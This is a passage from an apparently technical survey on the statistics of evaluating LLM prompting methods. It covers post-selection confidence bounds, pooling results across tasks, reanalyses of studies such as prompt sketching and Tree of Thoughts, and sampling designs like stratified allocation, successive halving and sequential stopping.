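A score on fresh items applies to the prompt that the optimiser returned, and another run might return a better or worse one. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, therefore try to evaluate the selection rule as well. Their method, SIREN, starts with a fixed shortlist of prompts and a pool of items that the optimiser hasn't used. It repeatedly splits the pool, uses one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them, and averages the weighted scores. A bootstrap then gives an interval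 that accounts for uncertainty in both the weighting and the scoring.

However, the weights in Zhang and colleagues' main experiments are nearly equal. A prompt that scores 78% gets a weight of 52%, and one that scores 70% gets 48%. The result is therefore close to the shortlist's average accuracy, which can be well below that of the prompt a team would use. They acknowledge that their rule and the optimiser's own choice can have different expected accuracies.

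### Confidence bounds for the winner

An evaluator with no fresh items can report a lower confidence bound that accounts for having selected the winner. If the lower bounds for all eight methods are correct at the same time in 95% of samples, the winner's bound is correct at least that often, whichever method wins.

Suppose method A's 78 right answers out of 100 were the best of eight scores. For all eight one-sided bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, the Šidák correction sets the confidence level of each at 0.95^(1/8), or 99.4%. This reduces the Wilson lower bound for method A's accuracy from 70.5% to 66.2%.

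This correction is stricter than necessary when the methods succeed on mostly the same items. In *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, Rink and Brannath (2025) make it less strict by redrawing the items many times, keeping all the models' results on each item together. In each redraw, they convert every model's score to its percentile among that model's own redrawn scores and record the highest percentile. The distribution of these maxima gives the correction, which is smaller when the models' scores rise and fall together. They then reweight the items to lower the winner's accuracy until the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one falls to the corrected significance level, and use that lowered accuracy as the bound.

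In Rink and Brannath's simulations, with 50 to 150 evaluation items, the bounds had reliable and sometimes slightly conservative coverage. Keeping several candidates until the final evaluation produced somewhat better models than choosing one earlier, especially in small samples. In an example with 175 tumour samples, six models all had an accuracy of 96.0%. The Wilson bound with a Šidák correction was 90.8%, while Rink and Brannath's bound was 92.8%, the same as the ordinary Wilson bound for one model chosen in advance.

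Their method requires that the evaluation items were not used to create the candidates. An optimiser that uses scores on the same items to write each new prompt breaks this condition, so its final prompt must still be tested on a fresh sample.

### Pooling results across tasks

Combining tasks can reduce 224 tests to one per pair of methods and makes better use of small samples. If d_t is the difference between two methods' scores on task t, the average difference over T tasks is the sum of the d_t divided by T. The standard error of this average depends on what the evaluator wants to generalise to.

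If the claim covers only the tested tasks, the sole uncertainty is in the items. With independent samples for each task,

SE = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE_T²)/T

If the tasks stand for a wider population of tasks, the standard error also has to reflect how much the method's advantage varies between them. It is then

SE = s/√T

where s is the standard deviation of the observed differences d_t. This already includes the error from sampling items. With few tasks, the evaluator should replace 1.96 by a multiplier from the t distribution, such as 2.36 for eight tasks.

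A sign test counts how many tasks favour each method and applies the coin-toss calculation from McNemar's exact test. With eight tasks, p = 2/256 = 0.008 if one method wins on all of them and 0.07 if it wins on seven. With five tasks, no result can be significant at the 0.05 level. The test assumes that the tasks are independent and that, under the null hypothesis, each is equally likely to favour either method. It makes no assumption about the distribution of the differences.

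Mitra and Mahmud's nine comparisons between original and optimised prompts show how much the choice of analysis matters. Test accuracy changed by −3.3, 10.5, 26.3, 4.8, 23.8, −2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.3 points. The table gives the results of four analyses, all based on the discordant items that the paper reports for each comparison.

| Analysis | Result | 95% interval or p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all 1,074 results | 3.9 points | 1.6 to 6.2 points |
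| Average, these nine comparisons only | 7.4 points | 2.8 to 12.0 points |
| Average, comparisons as a sample of a wider population | 7.4 points | −0.9 to 15.7 points |
| Sign test | 7 of 9 improved | p = 0.18 |

Pooling the items gives a smaller gain than the plain average because nearly three quarters of the results come from MMLU, where the prompts improved accuracy by only about 2 points. The plain average weights every comparison equally, so the two largest gains account for three quarters of the total. The optimised prompts clearly helped on the tested benchmarks taken together, but there is only weak evidence that they would help on a typical new one.

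Even the last two analyses are somewhat optimistic, because the nine comparisons aren't independent. They come from only five benchmarks, and the researchers used two models on four of them. Averaging the results within each benchmark leaves five differences, with a mean of 6.3 points and a standard error of 4.2.

The sign test's main weakness is low power. Suppose one method is truly 4 points better on each of eight tasks, with 100 items per task and 20% disagreement. A test of the average difference, using its item-based standard error, would be significant about 72% of the time, but the sign test only about 20%, because it requires a win on all eight tasks. The sign test's advantage is that a single very large gain, which can dominate an average, can't make it significant. An evaluator can report the average as the main result, along with the number of wins and the difference on each task,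 so that readers can see whether a few tasks produced the whole effect.

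## Have samples of 100 or 200 items separated prompting methods in practice?

Samples of 100 or 200 items have separated prompting methods when only one of them let the model reason in writing or search through many attempts, but rarely when both allowed reasoning. Readers can check this from published scores alone. Unless stated otherwise, the p-values below come from the two-proportion test for separate samples, and a paired test would usually give smaller ones.

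### The prompt sketching study

*Prompt Sketching for Large Language Models* (Beurer-Kellner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compared a new method, prompt sketching, with answer-only and chain-of-thought prompting. Prompt sketching gives the model a template with gaps to fill, such as "On the one hand [gap]. However, on the other hand [gap]", and a program inserts the fixed text as the model writes. The program can fill the gaps by greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, or with one of two new decoders, VAR and BEAMVAR, which keep several candidate texts and favour those that make the whole template most probable.

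The main experiments used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. To limit the cost of the OpenAI experiments, which came to about $4,000, the researchers scored 100 uniformly sampled items for each combination of task and configuration. The main results cover 60 combinations, or 6,000 answers, and an appendix gives a Clopper–Pearson interval for every score. Three of these intervals don't match their scores. For example, a score of 71% on Matrix Shapes is listed with the interval for 76%.

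Beurer-Kellner, Mueller and colleagues (2024) published a revised version under the same title at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The main text-davinci-003 scores are the same in both versions. The revision adds chain-of-thought results for a second model, Llama-2, changes some of that model's earlier scores, and increases the number of test cases in two side experiments from 10 to 100. According to the revision, nobody can now reproduce the new decoders' results on OpenAI models, because OpenAI has restricted the interface the decoders need.

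The next table gives the scores on the seven tasks with a chain-of-thought result. "Best sketch" is the highest score among the three decoders, and the chain-of-thought scores use greedy decoding.

| Task | Answer only | Chain-of-thought | Greedy sketch | Best sketch | p, chain-of-thought against answer only | p, best sketch against chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 8% | 56% | 57% | 59% | < 0.001 | 0.67 |
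| Tracking Shuffled Objects | 19% | 62% | 64% | 66% | < 0.001 | 0.56 |
| Multistep Arithmetic | 20% | 43% | 45% | 48% | < 0.001 | 0.48 |
| Date Understanding | 48% | 70% | 72% | 73% | 0.002 | 0.64 |
| Matrix Shapes | 61% | 77% | 81% | 85% | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| AQuA (algebra, multiple choice) | 31% | 37% | 40% | 47% | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions) | 68% | 71% | 69% | 77% | 0.64 | 0.33 |

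### What 100 items settled

On GSM8K, chain-of-thought raised accuracy from 8% to 56%. The 95% interval for the difference is 37 to 59 points, so there is a clear gain, though its size is uncertain. If both methods answered the same 100 items, at most 64 items were answered correctly by only one method, 56 by chain-of-thought and 8 by the other. Even in that case, which is the least favorable to chain-of-thought, the exact p-value is below one in a billion.

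Chain-of-thought was significantly better than answer-only prompting on five of the seven tasks, by 16 to 48 points, and all five results remain significant after a Holm correction for seven tests. They would also be significant on a paired mid-p test, regardless of how the two methods' mistakes overlapped. The gains on the other two tasks, 6 points on AQuA and 3 on StrategyQA, remain uncertain. A hundred items per task were therefore enough to separate the methods on five tasks, and far fewer would have been enough on GSM8K.

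The revised version reports another clear result, from a test in which a different OpenAI model had to call calendar, email and weather tools by writing a structured request. With an ordinary prompt, 38 of 100 requests were valid, and with a sketch all 100 were, because the template allows only valid requests.

### Sketching against chain-of-thought

Chain-of-thought is the most important comparison for the new method, since both let the model reason. The largest gain is on AQuA, from 37% to 47% with the BEAMVAR decoder. The two-proportion test gives p = 0.15, and the interval for the difference is −4 to 24 points. The 8-point gain on Matrix Shapes with the VAR decoder also has p = 0.15. None of the 21 comparisons with greedy chain-of-thought (three decoders on seven tasks) has a smaller p-value.

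A paired test might have given a different result. The AQuA gain would be significant on the mid-p test if the two methods disagreed on at most 24 items, and the Matrix Shapes gain if they disagreed on at most 16. The paper reports totals rather than item-level results, so readers can't count the disagreements. It also describes the sample as 100 random items "per task-decoder configuration", so it is unclear whether all the configurations answered the same items.

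The scores suggest that the two greedy methods answered the same items and got mostly the same ones right. With greedy decoding, sketching changed accuracy by +2, +3, −2, +2, +1, +2 and +4 points on the seven tasks. If the two methods had run on separate samples, each change would have had a standard error of about 6.6 points, and seven changes would be this close together in only about 1 in 500 studies.

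The evidence for a small average gain depends on how the standard error is estimated. The seven changes average 1.7 points. Treating the samples as separate gives this average a standard error of 2.5 points and a confidence interval from −3.2 to 6.6 points. Using the spread of the seven changes gives a standard error of 0.7 points and an interval from about 0 to 3.5 points (p = 0.05). Greedy sketching may therefore have helped slightly, but an improvement of 10 points on a typical task, which a reader might expect from the paper's "up to 10% points", is very unlikely.

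### Seven tasks out of eight

According to the abstract, sketching outperformed existing methods on 7 of 8 tasks. The eighth, Information Essentiality, has no answer-only or chain-of-thought score because the researchers adapted it to test whether a decoder can anticipate text that comes later in the template. Sketching is therefore claimed to have improved on every task where a comparison was possible, but whether it did depends on which scores are compared.

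| Sketching decoder | Comparison | Tasks improved, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Answer only | 7 |
| Greedy | Greedy chain-of-thought | 6 |
| Best of three | Greedy chain-of-thought | 7 |
| Best of three | Better of two standard chain-of-thought decoders | 6 |
| Best of three | Best of all four chain-of-thought decoders | 4 |

The second standard decoder is beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at each step. In the last row, chain-of-thought also uses the two new decoders, VAR and BEAMVAR, which work on any template. It scored higher there on Date Understanding (75% to 73%), Multistep Arithmetic (49% to 48%) and GSM8K (64% to 59%).

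The best sketch score for each task beat greedy chain-of-thought by 5.6 points on average, but choosing the best of three decoders on the same items used to score them inflates that gain. If the three decoders were equally accurate and disagreed on 20% of the items, the expected inflation would be 2.7 points. Using one decoder for every task would have given average gains of 1.7 points with greedy decoding, 3.3 with BEAMVAR and −0.1 with VAR.

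Even the direction of the changes is weak evidence. Six improvements in seven tasks have a sign-test p-value of 0.125.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also write that the new decoders brought "significant improvements" over greedy sketching on 5 of 8 tasks. By the two-proportion test, only the increase from 1% to 25% on Information Essentiality is significant. The next largest changes are 8 points on StrategyQA (p = 0.20) and 7 points on AQuA (p = 0.32).

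The appendix repeats four of the tasks with two worked examples in the prompt. Greedy sketching beat greedy chain-of-thought on all four, by 1 to 11 points. The average gain is 5.3 points, with a standard error of 3.2 when calculated for separate samples, so it is also not significant. Adding the examples made more difference than sketching did. It lowered chain-of-thought accuracy on Tracking Shuffled Objects from 62% to 46% (p = 0.02), possibly because the extra information confused the model, according to the paper.

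### Ten times as many items

The researchers reran only Matrix Shapes, the task whose results they describe as their best, with 1,000 items. They left the other tasks at 100 items because of the cost. The rerun needed 4,000 answers for four configurations, two thirds as many as all the main results combined.

| Method | 100 items | 1,000 items | Published 95% interval, 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
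| Answer only | 61% | 57.2% | 54% to 60% |
| Chain-of-thought | 77% | 77.9% | 75% to 80% |
| Greedy sketch | 81% | 81.4% | 79% to 84% |
| VAR sketch | 85% | 81.7% | 79% to 84% |

The gap between the best sketch and chain-of-thought shrank from 8 points to 3.8. This is expected when an evaluator reruns a task because its first result looked good. Nearly all the shrinkage came from the VAR score, which had been the highest in the small sample. VAR's advantage over greedy sketching fell from 4 points to 0.3, so on this task the new decoder added almost nothing to the template.

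The remaining gap of 3.8 points is significant (p = 0.03, with an interval of 0.3 to 7.3 points), although the published intervals for the two scores overlap. Paired data would almost certainly give a result at least as strong. If both methods were run on the same 1,000 items, the gap would be significant unless they disagreed on more than about 375 of them, and the scores allow at most 404 disagreements. Greedy sketching's 3.5-point lead over chain-of-thought is just short of significance on the test for separate samples (p = 0.05).

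The rerun supports a gain from sketching on Matrix Shapes, though about half as large as the small sample indicated. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that it confirms their main result and expect the other tasks to behave similarly, but the original gains on those tasks were mostly smaller. If the true gain on another task were also 3.8 points and the methods disagreed on 20% of items, a sample of 100 would detect the gain about one time in seven.

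Their side experiments show the effect of moving from 10 cases to 100. In a test with small number puzzles, VAR first solved 7 of 10 and BEAMVAR 6 of 10. With 100 puzzles, the order reversed, with VAR solving 62 and BEAMVAR 66. Reordering the template had let the model solve 10 of 10 puzzles, but it solved 98 of 100 in the larger test. The revised text still calls this "perfect accuracy". Even the original 10 out of 10 could not have established that, since its Wilson interval starts at 72%.

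In another test, the model had to find its way out of a dungeon. Greedy decoding succeeded in 9 of 10 dungeons and BEAMVAR in all 10, which is no evidence of a difference. With 100 dungeons, the results were 93 and 100. Because BEAMVAR never failed, the full paired table can be worked out from the totals, which is rarely possible. If both decoders faced the same dungeons, all seven discordant dungeons favour BEAMVAR, and the mid-p value is 0.008.

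### Llama-2 on 1,000 items

The researchers ran the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 on their own hardware, so they could test 1,000 items per task, or the full dataset if it was smaller. The scores imply about 370 items for Date Understanding and 250 for AQuA. The table compares greedy sketching with greedy chain-of-thought on both models, using the 2024 figures.

| Task | Change on text-davinci-003 (100 items) | Change on Llama-2 (up to 1,000 items) | p, Llama-2 |
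|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix Shapes | +4 | +13.7 | < 0.001 |
| StrategyQA | −2 | +8.3 | < 0.001 |
| GSM8K | +1 | +4.4 | 0.03 |
| Date Understanding | +2 | +4.3 | 0.23 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | +2 | +3.1 | 0.09 |
| Multistep Arithmetic | +2 | −0.7 | 0.64 |
| AQuA | +3 | −5.2 | 0.19 |

Larger samples separated the methods on three tasks. The largest gain was on Matrix Shapes, where the sketch scored 20.5% and chain-of-thought only 6.8%. But answer-only prompting scored 22.7%, so the sketch mostly recovered accuracy lost by using chain-of-thought. The paper suggests that Llama-2 probably cannot do Matrix Shapes or AQuA at all.

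The paper also says that the Llama-2 results largely confirm those for text-davinci-003. The average change is positive on both models (4.0 points on Llama-2), but the pattern across tasks differs. Greedy sketching lowered text-davinci-003's score only on StrategyQA, which had one of the largest gains on Llama-2. On GSM8K, BEAMVAR sketching scored 7.7 points above greedy chain-of-thought on Llama-2 and 3 points below it on text-davinci-003.

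The changes on Llama-2 also vary so much between tasks that the interval for a typical new task runs from −1.6 to 9.6 points, and testing more items per task would hardly narrow it.

### A gap of 70 points and its successors

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) found a much larger effect in *Tree of Thoughts*. Their method has the model propose several next steps, judge which look promising, and continue from the best. They tested it with GPT-4 on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Chain-of-thought prompting solved 4% of 100 puzzles, and Tree of Thoughts solved 74%.

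That difference is clear without a statistical test. If chain-of-thought never solves a puzzle that Tree of Thoughts misses, about eight puzzles would have been enough to detect it with 80% power using the mid-p test. A stricter comparison gives chain-of-thought 100 attempts at each puzzle and counts the puzzle as solved if any attempt is right. This raised its success rate to 49%, which is still significantly below Tree of Thoughts, by 25 points (p < 0.001).

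Yao and colleagues chose 100 relatively hard puzzles, numbers 901 to 1,000 in a collection of 1,362 sorted by how long people need to solve them. The Wilson interval for Tree of Thoughts, 65% to 82%, could therefore apply to similar puzzles but not to the whole collection. The gap might be smaller on easier puzzles because chain-of-thought would solve more of them.

Later researchers reused the same 100 puzzles to compare search methods with each other, but the sample is too small for that. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) reports 78%, after the researchers resolved some errors by hand, and describes this as surpassing Tree of Thoughts, which originally scored 74%. A gap of 4 items in 100 can't be significant on a paired test, since even a split of 4 to 0 has a mid-p value of 0.06. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports 81%, counting a puzzle as solved if either of two runs succeeded. That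 is 7 points above the original 74%, with p = 0.24 on an unpaired test. The gap would be significant on a paired test only if the methods disagreed on at most 11 puzzles.

The stronger case for the newer method is that it uses fewer tokens. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* used an average of 15,300 per puzzle, less than Tree of Thoughts. With that advantage, it needs only to be about as accurate, but 100 puzzles are also too few to show that the two methods' accuracies are within a few points of each other.

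### Six methods on 200 items

McDonald and colleagues, whose budget-limited samples were described earlier, tested ten models from 2023 and 2024. The table gives the average accuracy across these models for four of the six methods. Disambiguation QA is the task about ambiguous pronouns.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K | Disambiguation QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 77% | 75% | 86% | 58% |
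| Chain-of-thought | 79% | 74% | 89% | 60% |
| Self-consistency | 88% | 84% | 95% | 76% |
| System 2 Attention | 67% | 62% | 68% | 45% |

Chain-of-thought changed the average by −1 to +3 points compared with a standard prompt. For a single model with these GSM8K scores, the interval for the 3-point difference would be −3.5 to 9.5 points. The paper nevertheless describes a hypothetical company that switches from chain-of-thought to a standard prompt, and calls its accuracy "maintained" when it falls from 89% to 86%. A company making that decision would want to rule out a larger drop, which it can't do with 200 items.

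Self-consistency, which takes a vote among several answers, is the only method with large gains. McDonald and colleagues call its improvement of about 7% on GSM8K statistically insignificant. They say the improvement is relative to standard prompting, but the figure matches the increase from 89% with chain-of-thought to 95% with self-consistency. Even for a single model tested on 200 items, these scores would give p = 0.03, and the gaps on the other three datasets would give p-values of 0.02 or less. A test that compared the ten models' accuracies without pairing them would have much less power because the models differ so much.

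Self-consistency used almost exactly three times as many tokens as chain-of-thought, which implies three answers per item. If each answer has the same chance of being right, a majority vote of three can raise accuracy by at most 9.6 points. The limit rises to 14.8 points if the vote breaks three-way ties at random and wrong answers never agree. The gain on Disambiguation QA was 16 points, so something besides the vote probably contributed, such as different wording or more lenient marking, and a confidence interval would not reveal it.

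The results for one strong model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are closer to what an evaluator would see when choosing a method. Self-consistency averaged 83% across the four datasets and chain-of-thought averaged 79%, but the difference was significant only on MMLU. If the two methods disagree on 20% of items, the minimum detectable difference is 4.3 points even with all 828 items combined, so a true gap of 4 points would be at the limit of detection.

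System 2 Attention has the model rewrite the question without irrelevant material before answering it. It scored 10 to 18 points below the standard prompt, and each of these drops would be significant for a single model. The version of Tree of Thoughts in the same study scored 79% on GSM8K, below chain-of-thought. This version used only about 375 tokens per item, so it can't have been the full search that did well on the Game of 24.

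### Fourteen methods on almost 400 items

The software engineering study by Santana Junior and colleagues used larger samples and newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The next table gives averages over the four models for the three tasks scored by accuracy.

| Task | Plain instruction | Best of 14 methods | Gain | p, if the scores came from one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 66.2% | 73.7% | 7.4 | 0.02 |
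| Exception type prediction | 78.2% | 82.5% | 4.3 | 0.13 |
| Code question answering | 51.0% | 55.7% | 4.7 | 0.19 |

These p-values don't account for the precision gained by averaging scores over four models. But each winner is also the best of 14 methods. If 14 equally accurate methods disagreed on 20% of items, the best score on one model would be about 2.7 points too high. The gain on defect detection looks real after allowing for this, but the other two gains could be largely due to selection.

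The weak methods stand out more clearly. On exception type prediction, thread-of-thought prompting, which tells the model to work through the material in parts, scored 52.0%, 26 points below the plain instruction. Yet it was the best of the 14 methods on defect detection. On bug fixing and code summarisation, none of the 14 had a better average than the plain instruction.

The study's largest gain came from a method that searched the rest of the dataset for solved cases similar to each item and put them in the prompt. On writing test assertions, this raised the score from 25.2 to 65.4. The score is BLEU rather than accuracy, so a binomial interval doesn't apply, but a 40-point gain is hard to attribute to sampling, especially since the method was the best on all four models. The solved cases give the model new information about the expected answer, whereas most of the other methods only change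 the instructions.

The best method also depended on the model. Three of the four models mostly shared the same best methods, but on o3-mini, a reasoning model, assigning it a role such as code reviewer worked best on three of the ten tasks. Santana Junior and colleagues tested each model on fewer than 400 items per task, too few to reliably rank methods that were only a few points apart on one model.

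### Wording, personas and threats on recent models

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the Wharton School tested popular prompting advice on newer models. They used four wordings of the prompt and the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each question 100 times per wording, for a total of 158,400 answers.

A question counted as passed if the model got it right in at least 51, at least 90 or all 100 attempts. An instruction about how to format the answer made GPT-4o more consistent. The model got about 30% of the questions right every time with the instruction and 21% without it, with an interval of 4 to 14 points for the difference. But the share of questions it got right in at least 51 attempts differed by only 1.5 points, with an interval from −4.5 to 7.6.

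Politeness had no consistent effect. By the same standard, GPT-4o-mini did 6.6 points better with "Please" than with "I order you" (p = 0.006), while GPT-4o did 4.0 points worse (p = 0.07). The report makes 36 such comparisons between wordings without correcting for their number, and the result for GPT-4o-mini would not be significant after such a correction. On single questions, the choice between the two phrases changed GPT-4o's success rate by up to 63 points, in both directions, but these effects cancelled out across the benchmark.

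The widths of the intervals also give an estimate of how often two prompts disagree on one model, which an evaluator needs to know when planning a study. By the 51-attempt standard, the versions with and without the formatting instruction disagreed on about 17% to 19% of questions, and the polite and commanding versions on about 8% to 11%. The prompts would disagree more often on single attempts, because chance affects each answer. The 20% used in earlier calculations is therefore a reasonable assumption for different prompts on one model, while 10% may suit small changes of wording.

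The intervals for the 51-attempt standard extend 4 to 7 points on each side, even with a hundred attempts per question, because there are only 198 questions.

Later reports in the series reached similar conclusions. *Prompting Science Report 3* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested offers of tips and threats of punishment on the same 198 questions and on 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. Search Engine Journal summarises the result as no effect on benchmark performance. Results on individual questions again swung widely, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict the swings.

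*Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found that giving a model the persona of a world-class expert did not reliably improve its accuracy, while the persona of a layperson or a toddler often reduced it. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* reports that this pattern held for most of the six models tested on graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law.

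Results agree across models, so tips and expert personas are unlikely to have a large benefit. They could still add 2 or 3 points, which samples of 100 to 200 questions would usually miss. A gain that small hardly matters to most users, since it is no substitute for a better model, but a paper that reports one can't support the claim with a sample of this size.

### Are current gaps large enough to detect?

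The next table lists prompting effects on models from 2024 to 2026 and the number of paired items needed to detect each with 80% power. The item counts are based on an assumed disagreement rate of 20% for gaps below 10 points and 30% for larger gaps. The figures for Qwen models and for optimised prompts come from studies described in earlier sections.

| Comparison | Gap | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
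| With or without a formatting instruction, GPT-4o, 51-attempt standard | 1.5 points | about 7,000 |
| Chain-of-thought or requested direct answers, Qwen4-Max | 2.7 points | about 2,100 |
| Optimised or original prompts, average of 17 runs | 5.2 points | about 570 |
| Best of 14 methods or plain instruction, defect detection | 7.4 points | about 280 |
| Chain-of-thought or forced direct answers, Qwen4-Max | 16.0 points | about 85 |
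| Reasoning mode on or off, a small Qwen model | 24.1 points | about 35 |

Samples of 100 or 200 items can detect only the last two effects, and in both, one configuration stops the model from reasoning at length. The smaller gaps are typical of current comparisons, in which both prompts leave the model free to reason. The two rows for Qwen4-Max show much of the reason for the change since 2023. Current models often reason without being asked, so telling them to think step by step adds less than it did for text-davinci-003.

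High scores on older benchmarks also limit what a sample can show. If the baseline already answers 97 of 100 items correctly, another method can improve on at most three, so even a perfect score would not be a statistically significant improvement.

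## Can a fixed budget be spent better than on one uniform sample?

A fixed number of calls can yield more information than it does when every method answers every item in one uniform sample. An evaluator can set how many items come from each difficulty level, drop weak methods early, stop once the evidence is strong enough, or pick the items that best predict the full score. Each design saves calls only under certain conditions, and each changes which confidence intervals and tests are valid.

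### Sampling by difficulty level

In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the benchmark into groups, called strata, and draws a set number of items at random from each. Let W_h be group h's share of the benchmark, p_h the method's accuracy in that group and n_h the number of items drawn from it. The estimated accuracy is the sum of the group scores, each multiplied by W_h, and

SE = √(Σ W_h² · p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h)

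To see where a saving could come from, split the variance of a single item in a uniform sample into two parts:

p(1 − p) = Σ W_h · p_h(1 − p_h) + Σ W_h · (p_h − p)²

Proportional allocation, in which each group's share of the sample equals its share of the benchmark, removes the second part. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) shows that stratifying this way gains nothing when all groups have the same accuracy, because the second part is then already zero.

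Suppose methods A and B, with true accuracies of 78% and 70%, have these results on a benchmark with three difficulty levels.

| Level | Share of benchmark | Method A | Method B | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 98% | 96% | 4% |
| Medium | 30% | 76% | 60% | 40% |
| Hard | 20% | 31% | 20% | 30% |

The next table compares three ways to draw 100 items. Neyman allocation makes n_h proportional to W_h · √(p_h(1 − p_h)), which gives the smallest standard error for a single score.

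| Design | Easy, medium, hard items | SE, method B | SE, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | left to chance | 4.6 points | 4.4 points |
| Proportional | 50, 30, 20 | 3.5 points | 4.4 points |
| Neyman (for method B) | 30, 45, 25 | 3.2 points | 3.9 points |

Proportional allocation improves the estimate of method B's own score as much as 70 extra items would. It barely improves the estimate of the difference between the methods, because pairing has already removed most of the effect of item difficulty. Neyman allocation improves the paired comparison about as much as 26 extra items would, because it moves items away from the easy group, where the methods rarely disagree.

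With unequal shares, the evaluator has to weight the group scores, because a plain average over the Neyman sample would put method B at about 61% instead of 70%. The Wilson interval and McNemar's test assume a uniform sample, so the evaluator also needs the stratified standard error.

Neyman allocation also requires knowing how variable the results are in each group, which the evaluator must first estimate (*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, 2026). A small pilot can make this estimate badly wrong. For example, method B has an 8% chance of getting all five medium pilot items right, in which case the estimated variability is zero and the formula assigns that group no further items. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Cai and Rafi that noise from a small pilot can make estimated Neyman allocation less efficient than equal shares. *TS-Neyman*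 (2026) therefore proposes updating the allocation as results come in. Each extra item in a group helps less than the one before, because it lowers that group's term in the variance by an amount proportional to 1/(n_h(n_h + 1)), where n_h is the number of items already sampled from the group.

Real strata are less informative than the ones in this example. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) formed strata by having a cheaper model answer every benchmark item ten times. They put the items on which all ten answers agreed into one stratum and divided the rest into four by how much the answers varied. On MMLU-Redux, a cleaned selection of 3,000 MMLU items, proportional allocation reduced the mean squared error to 91% of uniform sampling's, and approximate Neyman allocation reduced it to 84%. Across four benchmarks, approximate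 Neyman allocation needed 15% to 28% fewer items for the same precision.

Liu and colleagues designed the method for tasks where experts have to grade each answer. With a published answer key, grading is free, so the method saves only on model calls. In their MMLU-Redux test, 144 items worked as well as 200. At 43.84 cents per long answer, using 56 fewer items saves about $25, but the cheaper model has to write 30,000 answers first. The method could still save money if the team reuses the groups for many configurations. Difficulty labels that come with a benchmark cost nothing, so using them for proportional allocation is a safe, small improvement for single scores.

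### Dropping weak prompts early

A team that only wants to find the best of several prompts doesn't need a precise score for the worst. Statisticians call this search best-arm identification, after "one-armed bandit" slot machines. A common method is successive halving, also called sequential halving, which divides the budget into equal phases, tests all remaining prompts equally in each phase, and then drops the lower-scoring half.

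With eight prompts and 800 calls, there are three phases of about 266 calls each. This version runs all remaining prompts on the same new items in each phase and keeps their earlier results.

| Phase | Prompts | New items per prompt | Calls | Total items per remaining prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 33 | 264 | 33 |
| 2 | 4 | 66 | 264 | 99 |
| 3 | 2 | 133 | 266 | 232 |

A uniform design would give each prompt 100 items. Suppose the best prompt has an accuracy of 78%, the next 74% and the other six 60%, and the top two disagree on 20% of items. By the normal approximation, the uniform design picks the best prompt about 82% of the time and successive halving about 91%. The six weak prompts almost never win under either design, but successive halving uses far fewer calls on them.

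Successive halving helps less when there are many close rivals. If the best prompt is 8 points ahead of seven equal ones, the uniform design finds it about 84% of the time. Successive halving drops it in the first phase, after 33 items, about 9% of the time, so it can find the best prompt at most about 91% of the time.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to prompts in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*. Their framework, TRIPLE, includes successive halving and continuous rejection, which can drop a prompt after any call. They tested four models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and focused on 12 of 47 tasks, leaving out those on which every prompt did very well or very badly. With 30 candidate prompts and 150 calls, these two methods chose prompts that scored 12% to 16% higher on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 than those chosen by uniform testing.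 These are relative gains, so a 12% gain on a score of 50% is 6 points. At that budget, successive halving tests each prompt on only one item before it drops half of them.

They also improved on UCB, a bandit method that some prompt optimisers use, by 3% to 7%. UCB is designed to get as many right answers as possible during the test itself, so it keeps sampling prompts that already look good. But finding the best prompt also requires enough data on the alternatives.

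Two other versions of TRIPLE share information between prompts with similar text. One groups the prompts and looks for the best group first, and the other trains a small model to predict a prompt's score from its text. Both can work even when there are more prompts than calls. When Shi and colleagues put their methods into an existing prompt optimiser with a budget of 150 calls, average accuracy over the 12 tasks was 59% with uniform testing, 66% with continuous rejection and about 71% with these two versions.

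The advantage over uniform testing shrank as the budget grew, and at 30 calls per prompt all the methods did about equally well. A team with 100 items for each of eight prompts can therefore expect a smaller gain than these percentages, unless its best prompts are very close in performance.

The scores from halving are unsuitable for a results table. Dropped prompts have scores that are too low on average, because a prompt is more likely to be dropped after an unlucky run. The winner and the baseline still need a fresh sample, as after any other selection.

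### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

Some evaluators check the p-value as results arrive and stop when it falls below 0.05. This raises the false-positive rate because each look is another chance to get a significant result by luck. Suppose two methods are equally accurate and the evaluator tests the difference after every 100 items. With two looks, the chance that at least one is significant is about 8%. It rises to 14% with five looks, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty, and it approaches 100% if the evaluator never stops looking. Ordinary confidence intervals have the same problem, as *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes.

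*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) notes that evaluators routinely cut runs short because of budget limits, interim results or a provider withdrawing a model. The ordinary test remains valid if the money runs out at a point unrelated to the results, but not if the evaluator stops because the gap looks convincing or buys more items because it doesn't.

An evaluator who wants only one or two interim checks can plan them in advance and use a stricter p-value cut-off. With two looks, for example after 100 and 200 items, a cut-off of 0.029 at each keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. The maximum sample must be about 11% larger than a single test would need for the same 80% power.

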